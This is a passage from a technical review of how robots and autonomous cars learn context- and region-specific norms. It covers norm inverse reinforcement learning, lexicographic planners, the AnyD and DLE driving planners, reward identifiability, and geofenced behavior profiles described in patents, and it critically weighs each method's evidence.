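Earlier work specified by hand how norms depend on context. *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019) gives each norm conditions that activate and deactivate it, a sanction for breaking it, and a priority. If one active norm requires the robot to be in the bathroom and another forbids it, the robot follows the one with the higher priority.

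Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, learn the activation from demonstrations instead. Each norm k has its own reward function Rₖ, and R₀ is the reward for the robot's task. A small neural network takes the state and context and outputs an activation score αₖ for each of them. The scores are at least 0 and add up to 1. The robot then maximizes the weighted sum

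r(s|x) = α₀R₀(s) + α₁R₁(s) + … + α_K R_K(s)

or, in another version, only the reward function with the highest score. Training adjusts the scores and the reward functions together to make the expert's actions as likely as possible.

The two versions treat priority differently. Suppose the scores at the bathroom door are 0.3 for the task and 0.7 for privacy, and that entering is worth 10 for the task and −5 for privacy. The weighted sum is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the robot stays out. If the task becomes urgent and entering is worth 20, the sum is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, and the robot goes in. A robot that follows only the highest-scoring norm would stay out in both cases. The weighted version suits norms that people break for a good reason, while the highest-score version is closer to a hard constraint.

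Keeping the context out of the state also saves computation. In one simulated test, a robot waiter crosses a cocktail party on its way to the kitchen. It should serve guests who want something and avoid disturbing the others. If each guest either wants a drink or doesn't, five guests give 2⁵ = 32 possible contexts, and ten give 1,024. A planner with the context in its state would have to handle all of them. Guo and colleagues plan once per reward function over the robot's positions alone, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

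In a harder test, a slow supply car follows a marathon runner and should drive to a supply stop only if the runner pauses there. With five stops, the car learned to help while seldom interrupting. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the only one of three established methods fast enough for the comparison, helped less often. This older method took less time per training step at the sizes tested, but its running time grew exponentially. All the experts were simulated. The new method also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the context, which seems doubtful at the party, since a guest who has just received a drink presumably stops wanting one.

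### Objectives in a different order

A weighted sum lets an agent trade one objective for another, so enough saved time can make up for any amount of risk. A lexicographic ordering prevents this because the agent optimizes its most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties.

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, let the context determine the priority order of the objectives. In their driving example, pedestrian safety comes first in busy urban areas, and travel time comes first on highways. In a construction zone, the order is avoiding uneven road surfaces, pedestrian safety, then speed.

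Separate plans for separate contexts can conflict where they meet. A car's urban plan may send it toward the highway while its highway plan sends it back, so it circles forever. Rustagi and colleagues' planner first computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then merges the policies, using in each state the one for that state's context, and checks whether the car can reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the planner recomputes the policies of the less important contexts, as ranked by the designer, while holding the others fixed.

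The planner was tested in simulation on an underwater robot that collects samples, a warehouse robot and a taxi. The table shows how often each reached its goal.

| Planner | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged policies without repair | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| With repair, contexts given | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With repair, contexts inferred | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

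For the last row, the planner inferred each state's context from ten expert trajectories. The taxi's result varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 36 points, and Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to states assigned the wrong context. This is the same error as in the mislabeled room, and here it may prevent the taxi from ever arriving.

Strict orderings have a more serious weakness. If travel time comes strictly before safety on a highway, saving one second outweighs any danger to a stranded motorist walking along the shoulder. The ordering is reasonable only because highways usually have no pedestrians. A designer would have to add a safety limit that holds in every context. The designer also supplies the orderings instead of having the planner learn them from people, and Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an ethical choice as well as a technical one.

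### Features that matter more or less

A robot arm can pass freely over a cold stove, but it should keep some distance from a warm one and more from a hot one. A method that learns a separate reward for each temperature would treat these as three different preferences. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that a person's preference for safety over speed stays the same, and that heat only changes how much the distance to the stove matters.

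Calibrated features let a feature's effect on the reward depend on context. A small neural network takes a base feature φᵢ, such as distance to the stove, together with the full state, and outputs an adjusted value φ′ᵢ. The values of φ′ᵢ at two steps and ten steps from the stove should be the same when the stove is off, but far apart when it is hot. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted features, with weights θ that don't depend on context.

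If the adjustment only multiplies a feature by g(x), it is mathematically the same as a context-dependent weight, θ × g(x). The advantage is that the adjusted feature can be reused across users. A robot with 20 users and 10 stove temperatures would otherwise need 200 separate rewards. If the users agree on how heat matters, it needs only 20 sets of weights and one calibrated feature.

To train a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which of them it better respects that one feature. The person can also answer that there is no difference. The model turns the adjusted values into a predicted answer:

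P(s₁ preferred) = exp(φ′(s₁)) / [exp(φ′(s₁)) + exp(φ′(s₂))]

The loss for one question is −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the person picks the first state, and y is 1 if they pick the first state, 0 for the second and 0.5 for no difference. Suppose the network outputs 3 for the first state and 1 for the second, so P is about 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks the first state and 2.13 if they pick the second. If they see no difference, the loss is 1.13, and training can lower it to 0.69 by making the two values equal. Training gives extra weight to "no difference" answers because the network learns from them where a feature has stopped mattering.

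The robot then learns θ from ordinary preference questions, in which the person picks the better state. It can learn only the combined effect of the weights and the adjustments from these answers alone, so it uses the answers to the questions about single features to separate the two.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil near a stove and other things to avoid. Simulated users answered the questions. They compared the method with networks that learned a shared representation from many training preferences. With calibrated features, the robot needed about a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 questions. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features instead of one.

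The tenfold reduction doesn't count the 100 to 300 questions that each method used beforehand to learn its representation. Suppose each method starts with 100 questions, and a new task then takes 5 more instead of 50. The total for one task falls only from 150 to 105, but for twenty tasks that share the same features, it falls from 1,100 to 200. The method is therefore useful mainly for a robot that has to learn many tasks.

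In one study, 12 people each answered 100 questions about each of two features. They rated every calibrated version above the original feature, and rated the version trained on 50 questions above the one trained on 25, with little improvement at 100. For distance to a person while carrying a sharp utensil, six participants had roughly the same preference and the other six had five different ones. People may therefore agree less about how context matters than the efficient version of the method requires.

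In simulation, the learned features didn't become fully flat when the stove was off or the cup was empty, which is the case that motivates the method, because randomly chosen questions seldom covered those conditions. The method also needs base features that people can understand. It doesn't need a list of context variables, since the network learns which parts of the state matter.

### When the context is hidden

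Sometimes nobody has recorded the context. A company may have driving logs from many towns without the town names, or a robot in a new place may have only the behavior of the people around it as a guide. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) trains two networks on unlabeled demonstrations of different tasks. One infers a hidden context m from a single demonstration, and the other computes a reward from the state, the action and m.

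Under ordinary training, the reward network can ignore m and fit an average of all the tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between m and behavior, which measures how much observing the behavior reduces uncertainty about m. With two equally likely contexts, the mutual information is zero if the learned reward produces the same behavior in both, and one bit if the behavior always reveals the context. Mutual information is too hard to compute exactly here, so the training instead uses how well the inference network recovers m from simulated behavior.

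In one experiment, a simulated point had to move around a barrier to a goal whose position was the hidden context. After one demonstration for a new goal, the point had to get around a barrier that had moved to the other side. Policies copied from demonstrations still steered toward the old gap and scored about −29. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9, close to the expert's −5. A baseline without a context variable also scored −29 because it had learned an average reward across goals, another form of the pooling error.

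One demonstration is enough when each goal produces clearly different behavior, but local customs are often less clear-cut. Suppose a car is equally likely to be in the town where drivers yield to pedestrians 9 times in 10 or the one where they yield 2 times in 10. If it detects one driver yielding, the probability that it is in the more courteous town rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. After three drivers have yielded, the probability is about 99%.

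Context that the demonstrator knows but the learner doesn't have causes a different problem. Suppose a driver prefers the main road but takes a street past a school on the nine days in ten when the main road is closed. An algorithm without data on the closures will infer that the driver prefers the school street, and will choose it even when the main road is open. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this error in a small simulated environment with the same 90-to-10 split, where standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong preferences. When the algorithm inferred the hidden context as it learned, the resulting agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

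The learner may also have to do something that no expert demonstrates. Vuorio and colleagues use a puzzle with two doors, where opening the one with gold behind it gives a reward of 10 and opening the one with a tiger gives −100. The expert knows which door has the gold and opens it. A learner that copies the expert without this knowledge picks a door at random and gets −45 on average. If listening has a reward of −1 and always reveals where the tiger is, listening first gives a total of 9, ignoring discounting. Similarly, a newly arrived car should slow down to read a sign that locals pass every day without slowing. The learner can't infer the value of such caution from the demonstrations, so the designer has to estimate it.

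### Different values or a different place

The methods in this section explain differences in behavior in incompatible ways. Yu and colleagues assume that actions have the same effects in every context, so different behavior must reflect different rewards. Vuorio and colleagues assume that the reward is the same everywhere and only the effects of actions differ. Demonstrations may fit both assumptions equally well, for the following reasons:

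1. People choose an action partly for its immediate reward and partly for where it leads.
2. Their behavior reveals only the combined value of the two.
3. Both the rewards and the places that actions lead to can differ from one location to another.
4. A difference in behavior can therefore come from either, and behavior alone may not show which.

The earlier calculation put the net penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian at about 2.2 in the first town and −1.4 in the second. If the time saved is worth 1.8 in both towns, the expected penalty before subtracting that value is 4 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Perhaps pedestrians in both towns step out in front of a car half the time, but drivers assign a penalty of 8 to a near miss in the first town and only 0.8 in the second. Alternatively, drivers in both towns may assign a penalty of 8, but pedestrians step out 50% of the time in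 the first town and 5% in the second. Either explanation produces the same yielding rates.

The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a school opens in the second town and pedestrians there begin to step out half the time. Drivers there will now yield 9 times in 10 if they have the same values as drivers in the first town, but will still yield only 2 times in 10 if they care less. A car trained on the old data could be badly wrong about what people expect of it.

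The second premise has a mathematical proof. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the same exponential choice rule as the earlier two-town calculation, applied to long-term value. They show that one can pick any function v(s) for the long-term value of each state and still find a reward that produces exactly the observed behavior:

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

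Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of each action, λ sets how random the choices are, and the sum runs over the possible next states. With 100 states and 3 actions, there are 300 unknown rewards. Behavior provides only 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that many algorithms avoid the problem by tacitly assuming that people don't look ahead. That assumption contradicts the first premise and is hard to believe of drivers.

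Data from a second place can help identify people's rewards if we assume the rewards are the same in both places. Under that assumption, if the known transition probabilities differ enough between the places, people's behavior determines the rewards up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether they differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. But whether the rewards are the same is the question at issue. The data can refute the assumption if no single reward fits the behavior in both places, but they can't confirm it, because a separate reward for each place will always fit too.

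Other kinds of data can narrow the possibilities. In the two-town example, counting how often pedestrians step out would help a lot, provided that time is worth the same to both groups of drivers. Observing the same people under different conditions also helps, such as drivers from one town who visit the other, or local drivers before and after a crossing gets a traffic light. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner who can choose the environments needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. Researchers can't rearrange a town, but they could put drivers from both towns through the same crossings in a simulator, as long as the drivers don't bring their expectations about pedestrians with them. Researchers can also ask people what they would object to. Restricting the reward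 to a few features also reduces the number of unknowns, at the risk of leaving out a feature that matters.

Rolland and colleagues prove that an unrestricted reward can't be fully identified, however many experts the learner observes, if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the person's actions and of everything else, such as the hour of the day. Adding 5 to the reward of every action at night, for example, doesn't change which action is best at night, so behavior can't reveal it. This is harmless for a car that only has to choose among actions at a given hour, but it matters for a delivery company that decides whether to send its robots out at night or by day. It also matters for any system that must keep a learned cost below a fixed limit, because the added constant can move an action from one side of the limit to the other.

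## Driving models that take the region as an input

A driving model can adapt to a region without representing why people there drive differently. If engineers train a policy instead of a cost function, the model only has to copy or anticipate local drivers, and the region becomes one more input alongside the camera image and the speed. AnyD, which Zhu and colleagues motivated with turns on red, copies human drivers. The Dynamically Local-Enhancement (DLE) planner anticipates what other cars will do. In the papers' own tests, both outperformed most models that don't use location, but location accounts for less of the improvement than one would infer from the headline figures.

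### How AnyD uses a city label

AnyD receives a front camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command (left, forward or right) and the name of the city. It outputs five positions for the car over the next 2.5 seconds. A standard image network first turns the image into 512 channels, each a coarse map of where some visual pattern appears. The city's name selects a row of 512 numbers, called the city's embedding. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network, so cities where people drive alike can end up with similar embeddings.

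The embedding changes how strongly each channel counts, in four steps:

1. An attention layer compares the embedding with the image's channels and computes a weight for every channel. It has three parallel parts, called heads, which can specialize in different kinds of region.
2. Each head also outputs one extra number, the updated region token, which sets how much that head counts for this city and image.
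3. AnyD multiplies each head's channel weight by its token, adds the three products, and scales the channel by the sum.
4. A separate branch for each navigation command turns the scaled channels and the speed into positions, and the command selects the branch.

Suppose one channel responds to red lights, and the three heads give it weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. In a city with tokens of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the channel is scaled by 1.4. In a second city with tokens of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it is scaled by 0.8, so a red light influences the planned path less there.

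The main training loss is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions. Most driving is straight ahead, so the branches for turns get few examples. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, which is lower when the branch for the recorded maneuver predicts the actual path better than the other two branches do. Suppose the car turned right, and the right-turn branch misses the path by 1 meter, the forward branch by 3 and the left-turn branch by 6. The right-turn branch's share is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.88, and the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the forward branch also missed by only 1 meter, the loss would be about 0.70, and training would make the two branches' predictions more different. A second contrastive loss makes the tokens of images from the same city more similar and those of images from different cities less similar.

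### How much of AnyD's improvement comes from location

Zhu and colleagues combined three public datasets, Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo, into about 245,000 training samples from ten American cities and Singapore. The table gives the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted positions and the human driver's.

| Model | Uses location | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Older imitation baseline | No | 1.32 |
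| Newer baseline, BEV Planner | No | 1.24 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own planner | No | 1.16 |
| The same planner with the city label appended | Yes | 1.14 |
| With the attention module instead | Yes | 1.09 |
| With the attention module and both contrastive losses (AnyD) | Yes | 1.05 |

The error falls by 0.27 meters from the first row to the last, and 0.16 of that comes from a better planner that doesn't use location. At most 0.11 meters, or about 40%, is due to location, and even this is a generous estimate. Appending the label lowers the error by only 0.02, and the contrastive loss for commands, which needs no location, lowers it by another 0.02 when added to the attention module alone. The module also gives the network more ways to process an image. With one head instead of three, the error was 1.20, worse than the planner without location. A version with three heads and shuffled city labels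 would show how much the label itself contributes, but none of the comparisons includes one.

More data helped about as much as location. SelfD, an earlier method without a location input, reached 1.02 after extra training on ten hours of unlabeled YouTube driving videos. AnyD reached 0.97 with the same videos, so location still seems to help.

The results for single cities are mixed. TCP, another model without location, had an average error of 1.22 but beat AnyD by 2 to 3 centimeters in Pittsburgh, Austin and Singapore. These differences are tiny, but one would expect location to help in Pittsburgh, which has the Pittsburgh left, and in Singapore, the only city in the data where people drive on the left. AnyD's errors also tend to be larger in cities with little data.

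Average error is a poor measure of whether a car follows local norms, because most driving looks the same everywhere and an illegal turn on red adds little to an average over thousands of ordinary moments. AnyD had a lower error than the planner without location on right turns (1.19 versus 1.43) but a slightly higher one at stop signs (0.66 versus 0.63). Zhu and colleagues don't report right turns on red separately, and New York City isn't among the eleven cities.

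The city label also carries information that has nothing to do with norms. The nuScenes data come from Singapore and Boston, as *CityGen* (2026) notes in proposing a test that trains on one city and evaluates on the other. Each of the other nine cities also appears to come from a single dataset. The label therefore identifies which company's cameras took the picture, and some of the gain may come from adjusting to the camera. Zhu and colleagues attribute Miami's distinctive pattern of head weights to its tropical scenery, which is not a norm. Better evidence that AnyD learned norms comes from giving it the same image with different city embeddings. Its attention concentrated on the middle and right of the picture with Boston's embedding and moved to the left with Singapore's, which fits the side of the road people drive on in each city.

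All these figures are open-loop, meaning that the model predicts a path but doesn't drive it. Zhu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, where each action changes what the car sees next, in three towns in the simulator CARLA. They changed one town to left-hand traffic and filled another with faster, closer cars and jaywalking pedestrians. AnyD's driving score, the share of the route completed times a penalty factor for infractions, was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for BEV Planner. Some of this sizable improvement may come from AnyD's newer architecture, so their own planner without location would have been a better comparison.

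### A map that stores past traffic

*Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a car a summary of how traffic has behaved at each place on the map. A single policy, trained by reinforcement learning, is used everywhere. In the experiments, the reward is the same everywhere and only the other drivers differ. That a real setting works this way is one of the two assumptions that demonstrations alone can't verify.

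To build the summaries, they cut past traffic into short segments, each with a starting situation x and the trajectory X that followed. A conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, then learns to compress them. The encoder turns x and X into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to reconstruct X from x and z. The networks minimize

loss = −E[ln p(X|x,z)] + KL(q(z|X,x) ‖ p(z))

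The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second measures how much the encoder's output q differs from a fixed distribution p(z), which discourages the encoder from storing more in z than the decoder needs. For example, a car on a side road may wait or cut in from the same starting position, so z has to record which one it did.

For each location, the planner's software stores a histogram of the z values found there. Suppose one of the numbers in z separates cars that wait from cars that cut in. At a factory gate, 60% of segments might fall in the "cut in" range, compared with 5% on the open road beyond it (illustrative figures). These histograms make up the map memory, and engineers can update them as new records arrive, without changing the policy.

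While driving, the car builds a graph that combines the memory with what it perceives. Some nodes represent nearby vehicles and others pieces of lane, and each lane node carries the memory for its location. Edges link connected lanes, and link vehicles to the lanes they are in or beside. In each round of updates, every node computes new numbers from its current ones and the average of its neighbors'. The node of a truck waiting at the factory gate therefore includes information from the gate's history before the truck moves. The software then pools the vehicle nodes into one list of numbers, which the policy uses to choose whether to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or carry on.

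An extra term in the training objective rewards high mutual information between the pooled numbers and both the current situation and what happens next. The term's weight falls to zero as training proceeds. Training also hides the memory half the time so that the car can drive without it.

In principle, a car could use the DLE planner in a new district as soon as someone has recorded the traffic there, because the planner's histogram input describes the place. AnyD uses only a city label, so it has to learn a new embedding from local demonstrations. The simulated test doesn't show whether the DLE planner works in new districts, because it used the same four locations for training and testing.

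The DLE planner is a norm model only in a loose sense. Its reward is 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision, −10 for getting stuck, and small amounts for progress, speed and time, with no penalty for rudeness. The planner therefore learns what other drivers will probably do but not what they expect of the car. Where drivers brake for anyone who cuts in, the highest-reward policy may well be to cut in. An earlier version of the work, *Dynamically Local-Enhancement Planner for Large-Scale Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), included a small penalty for slowing other cars down.

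### Results against planners without a memory

Deng and colleagues compared the planner with several others in CARLA. The mixture of experts has a separate part for each location. Test-time adaptation keeps updating a policy's weights while the car drives. Reward and speed are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Relative size | Runs without a collision | Progress | Reward | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
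| Large global policy | 4 | 90.7% | 92.4% | 71.7 | 32.8 |
| Small policy, all locations | 1 | 82.8% | 87.7% | 69.9 | 35.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 4 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 79.6 | 55.1 |
| Test-time adaptation, large policy | 4 | 89.2% | 92.2% | 69.1 | 41.6 |
| Test-time adaptation, small policy | 1 | 69.6% | 78.7% | 75.3 | 64.1 |
| DLE planner | Slightly over 1 | 92.1% | 93.5% | 77.1 | 41.0 |

The DLE planner had the fewest collisions, while the mixture of experts had the highest reward and made slightly more progress, so which is better depends on how much one values speed. The DLE planner's main advantage is that it does about as well with a quarter of the parameters. Deng and colleagues cite AnyD as the inspiration for the mixture of experts, but the mixture is not a close stand-in for it. AnyD shares three heads among eleven cities, and its location module adds only about 0.1 million parameters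 to a network of 24.1 million.

Deng and colleagues don't state how many runs each planner made, but the baselines' percentages are consistent with about 200. If each made 200, the DLE planner crashed about 16 times and the large global policy about 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small policy crashed about 35 times, which is hard to explain by chance.

The memory, however, doesn't explain most of that gap. When Deng and colleagues removed both the memory and the mutual-information term, 90.2% of runs were free of collisions, so the two components together account for only about 2 of the 9 percentage points between the small policy and the full planner. The graph may account for much of the rest. The two components matter more for efficiency. Removing them lowered the reward from 77.1 to 70.6 and the speed score from 41.0 to 31.9, plausibly because a planner that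 has a record of where other cars tend to cut in can be less cautious elsewhere. Deng and colleagues never removed the memory alone, so its contribution is unknown.

### When the region is also a type of road

The four "regions" in this test are a highway, a roundabout, an unprotected left turn and a merge, all in one simulated town. Deng and colleagues gave the background drivers at each location a fixed style, including how aggressively they change lanes and how closely they keep to the speed limit. Each location has a different road type, so a planner that recognizes a roundabout from the lane map can predict how drivers there behave without identifying which roundabout it is. A better test would use two identical roundabouts with different driving styles. A planner without a memory of the two places could at best compromise between the styles until it had observed the traffic for a while.

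The 2025 version comes somewhat closer to this, with two merging scenarios in which other cars differ in how likely they are to change lanes in front of the planner's car. A policy trained only in the first scenario crashed in 72% of runs in the second. A policy trained only in the second never crashed in either, but earned 19% less reward in the first than a specialist in that scenario would. Deng and colleagues also trained a policy of the same size on both scenarios without giving it the location, and it crashed in 6% of runs. The DLE planner never crashed and earned 99% of the specialists' reward. But the road layouts differed too, so the car could have told the scenarios apart without a memory.

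Deng and colleagues also tested whether their encoder can distinguish real places. They divided the difference between two places' z values by the larger of the two within-place differences, so a score well above 1 means the places are distinct. For German highways and Interstate 80 in California, they report 9.5 in the text and 99.5 in the table. The other scores between places range from about 28 to 141, so 99.5 is probably right.

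The scores don't track regional driving culture, however. Interstate 80 and US-101, both Californian freeways, differ by 110.9, while US-101 and the German highways differ by only 41.8. If the encoder mainly measured national or regional custom, the German highways should differ more. The differences may instead reflect congestion, road layout or how each dataset was recorded. They may still help a planner, since a car should expect more sudden braking on a congested road, but they aren't evidence of different norms.

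Comparisons between real cities have the same problem. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner only on Boston data. Its error was 0.61 meters in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 meters in three districts of Singapore. Switching to the other side of the road presumably explains part of the increase. But the collision rate also varied from 0.10% to 0.51% among the three districts, which have the same traffic law, so road layout or traffic must matter as well.

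### Tests on real roads

Deng and colleagues also ran tests with a real car in an industrial district, on two overlapping loops of 1.0 and 2.1 kilometers. The baseline had the same training data but no information about the region. Safety drivers had to take over seven times with the baseline and once with the DLE planner. The DLE planner also averaged a higher speed, 31 km/h compared with 27 km/h.

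When a vehicle cut in front of the car at an industrial park entrance, the baseline kept going at 25 km/h and then braked sharply, while the DLE planner had already slowed to 15 km/h. On a stretch where delivery vehicles often park illegally, the DLE planner changed lanes early, but the baseline changed late and the safety driver took over.

This is better evidence than the simulation in one respect. The encoder put the busy entrance in a different group from a quiet entrance on the same stretch of road, so it must have picked up more than the road's shape. Knowing that trucks block a certain lane also clearly depends on the place. But the test was very short, since the reported distances per takeover, 0.606 and 4.215 kilometers, imply that each planner drove only about 4.2 kilometers, or two laps of the longer loop. If the planners were equally good, eight takeovers would split at least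 as unevenly as seven to one about 7% of the time. Repeated takeovers at the same spot would make the evidence even weaker.

In another real-road test, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026, *To Route or to Adapt?*) used a planner with a separate small module, or expert, for each of four training areas. The planner drove a car twice in the suburban area of Kashiwa, Japan, with the expert for that area switched on. The car completed the course on the first run. On the second, it crept 72 meters at no more than 0.23 meters per second and stopped. There was no run without the expert, so the test shows that such a planner can control a car, but not whether the local expert helps.

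Li and colleagues' offline tests are more informative about location as an input. On three unfamiliar maps, they measured how far each planned path strayed sideways from the direction of the starting lane. A network that adjusted the planner according to the map's coordinates strayed less than the expert from the nearest training area, but only because it planned to barely move. In its best run it strayed an average of 5.7 meters, compared with the expert's 13.7, but it planned to move only 12 meters forward in eight seconds, while the expert planned about 167. Li and colleagues withdrew the method as a solution and published it as a warning.

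The expert trained nearest to a location wasn't always a good match either. Just outside the Kashiwa area, the Kashiwa expert's error was 1.4 meters larger than that of the expert from distant Nagoya. In a dense urban area closest to the Hongo campus in Tokyo, the Hongo expert was the worst of the four. Coordinates show how close places are, but drivers and roads can change within a few streets.

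### Recognizing the region without being told

Signs, license plates and the side of the road people drive on often show which country a car is in. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GeoDrive-Bench*, tested whether such cues are enough to answer 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from six countries when the country's name is withheld. Seven small vision-language models answered between 42% and 61% correctly, and adding the relevant local rule raised each model's accuracy by 12 to 19 percentage points. A rule that didn't fit the scene lowered accuracy, because the models tended to follow whatever rule they received.

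One of these models recognized Britain, India and China from street scenes but still assumed that their school warning signs were yellow diamonds, so a location input that only named the country would not have helped. Ma and colleagues attributed 84% of a sample of its errors on Japanese scenes to the model lacking the local rule or failing to apply it. They then trained two models to give the same answers without the rule as they would have given with it. Accuracy rose from 58% to 76% for one model and from 61% to 77% for the other. The test involved no driving, and some questions are easy to guess. One model's accuracy fell only from 61% to 49% when it was given no image.

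The British company Wayve (2025) wrote that every new city strengthened its belief that one model can scale across "driving cultures". Its model adapted to American roads, including right turns on red, with 500 hours of US data, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, and training on British, American and German data together worked better in every country than training on local data alone. UKTN (2025) reported Wayve's claim that the model drove in Japan without maps on the first day, and that a month of local data then doubled its score on an internal measure. These are a company's claims about its own product. If they are right, they are good evidence for sharing data between countries, but they don't show that a location input is unnecessary, since local data still helped a great deal.

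Visual cues to a car's region are much weaker within a country than between countries, so the car may not be able to infer from them whether New York City's general ban on turning right on red applies.

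## Geofenced behavior profiles for autonomous vehicles

A car can look up its region instead of inferring it from the street. Its software compares the car's position with a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map, and applies whatever the map stores for the area inside. New York City's ban on turning right on red is easy to store this way.

Engineers use geofences for three purposes. A service area is the territory where a driverless car may operate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An exclusion zone is a place the car must not enter, such as a street closed for a parade. A geofenced behavior profile is a stored set of driving parameters, or a driving model, that changes how the car drives inside a mapped area.

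Several companies have described behavior profiles in patent documents. These documents show what a company claimed as its invention, which it may never have built. Even a granted patent is not evidence that the method works on the road.

### From recorded driving to a stored profile

Weast, Alvarez and colleagues (2021), in *Safe And Scalable Model For Culturally Sensitive Driving By Automated Vehicles*, a patent application assigned to the driver-assistance company Mobileye, start from the observation that people drive differently in New York than in Iowa. Companies can adapt a car to each place by sending out a test fleet with safety drivers and tuning the software by hand, but they would have to repeat this slow process in every new area. The application proposes to build the profile before the first driverless car arrives:

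1. Human-driven cars, possibly millions of them, upload records of how they accelerate, brake, steer and keep their distance. Insurers that monitor their customers' driving could also supply data.
2. Software matches each record to a lane and a road segment, then cuts it into maneuvers such as following a car, cutting in or turning left.
3. A neural network learns one maneuver at one location. From the lane layout and the recent movements of nearby vehicles, it predicts where a local driver would go next.
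4. A database links each of these models to its road segment. It also stores how often one maneuver follows another, for instance a 10% chance that a driver who is keeping to the lane will cut in.
5. The driverless car sends its location to the database and receives the matching models or a few parameters, such as the smallest gap at which drivers there pull out. The part of its software that chooses maneuvers treats them as constraints or suggestions.

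Weast and colleagues prefer recorded driving to letting the car learn as it goes, because people may behave differently around a car they recognize as driverless. They may cut it off or step in front of it more often, and the car would then learn from people taking advantage of it. Recorded driving has a similar weakness, because the application also allows data from automated cars. Once many cars follow the profile, new data will partly reflect driving that the profile produced.

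The database can also hold separate profiles for different hours, days of the week and weather. Suppose drivers pass a school at 20 mph during the morning drop-off and at 32 mph the rest of the day, and a fifth of the traffic passes during drop-off. A profile without the hour would store the average, 29.6 mph, so during drop-off the car would pass the school almost 10 mph faster than local drivers do. Adding the hour fixes this on school days. But the hour is only a proxy for the presence of children, so the car would also slow down during the holidays and would not slow down for an evening concert at the school.

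### Filtering out unsafe habits

Some local habits are dangerous, so Weast and colleagues combine the profile with a safety model, a set of formulas that define, for example, a safe distance behind another vehicle. During training, the network minimizes

L = (1/fN) Σ w (predicted position − actual position)²

where the sum runs over f future moments and N examples. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is a "discount" for states that the safety model classes as dangerous. If w is low for a tailgating driver, the network learns little from that driver.

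Giving unsafe driving a lower weight reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model learns only the following distance, and the safety model requires 22 meters. Out of 100 recorded drivers, 60 follow at 15 meters and 40 at 25 meters. The plain average is 19 meters. With a weight of 0.1 on the tailgaters, the model learns 23.7 meters, which is safe. But if 90 of the 100 drivers tailgate, it learns 20.3 meters, which is too close. The weighting works worst where the dangerous habit is most common. A weight of zero would solve this, but would leave only ten drivers to learn from.

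The car therefore also has to check its distance while it drives, and in the application it always operates under the safety model. Some illegal habits, such as speeding with plenty of room ahead, may pass both checks. The application includes a separate step that compares local behavior with the area's traffic rules.

### How other patents treat law and custom

*Regional Operation Modes For Autonomous Vehicles* (Cudak, Hardee and colleagues, 2015), an earlier application by Lenovo, describes keeping regional laws in one file and regional habits in another. A region can be as large as several states or as small as one street. Software gives every law and habit a priority from 1 to 5, and the priorities determine how the car drives. In one example, the speed limit is 60 mph and people usually drive 65. The limit gets a priority of 2 and the habit gets a 5, so the car follows the habit.

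The problem with this scale is that a rule can get a 5 either because it is necessary for safety or because it is very common. On the British 20 mph streets described earlier, where most drivers speed in free-flowing traffic, speeding could therefore outrank the law. Cudak and colleagues argue that a car can cause danger by departing from local habits, for instance if it merges in a way nobody expects and others have to swerve. That is a reasonable argument for matching how people merge, but a weaker one for speeding, since drivers behind a slower car can usually adjust.

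Their application also includes an unusual way to learn norms, in which a server instructs a car to depart from the local habit on purpose and record how people react. The car listens for horns, uses radar to detect sharp braking, and may photograph other drivers' faces to look for anger or fear. These reactions could provide evidence that demonstrations don't, because a honk is evidence that people demand the habit of each other.

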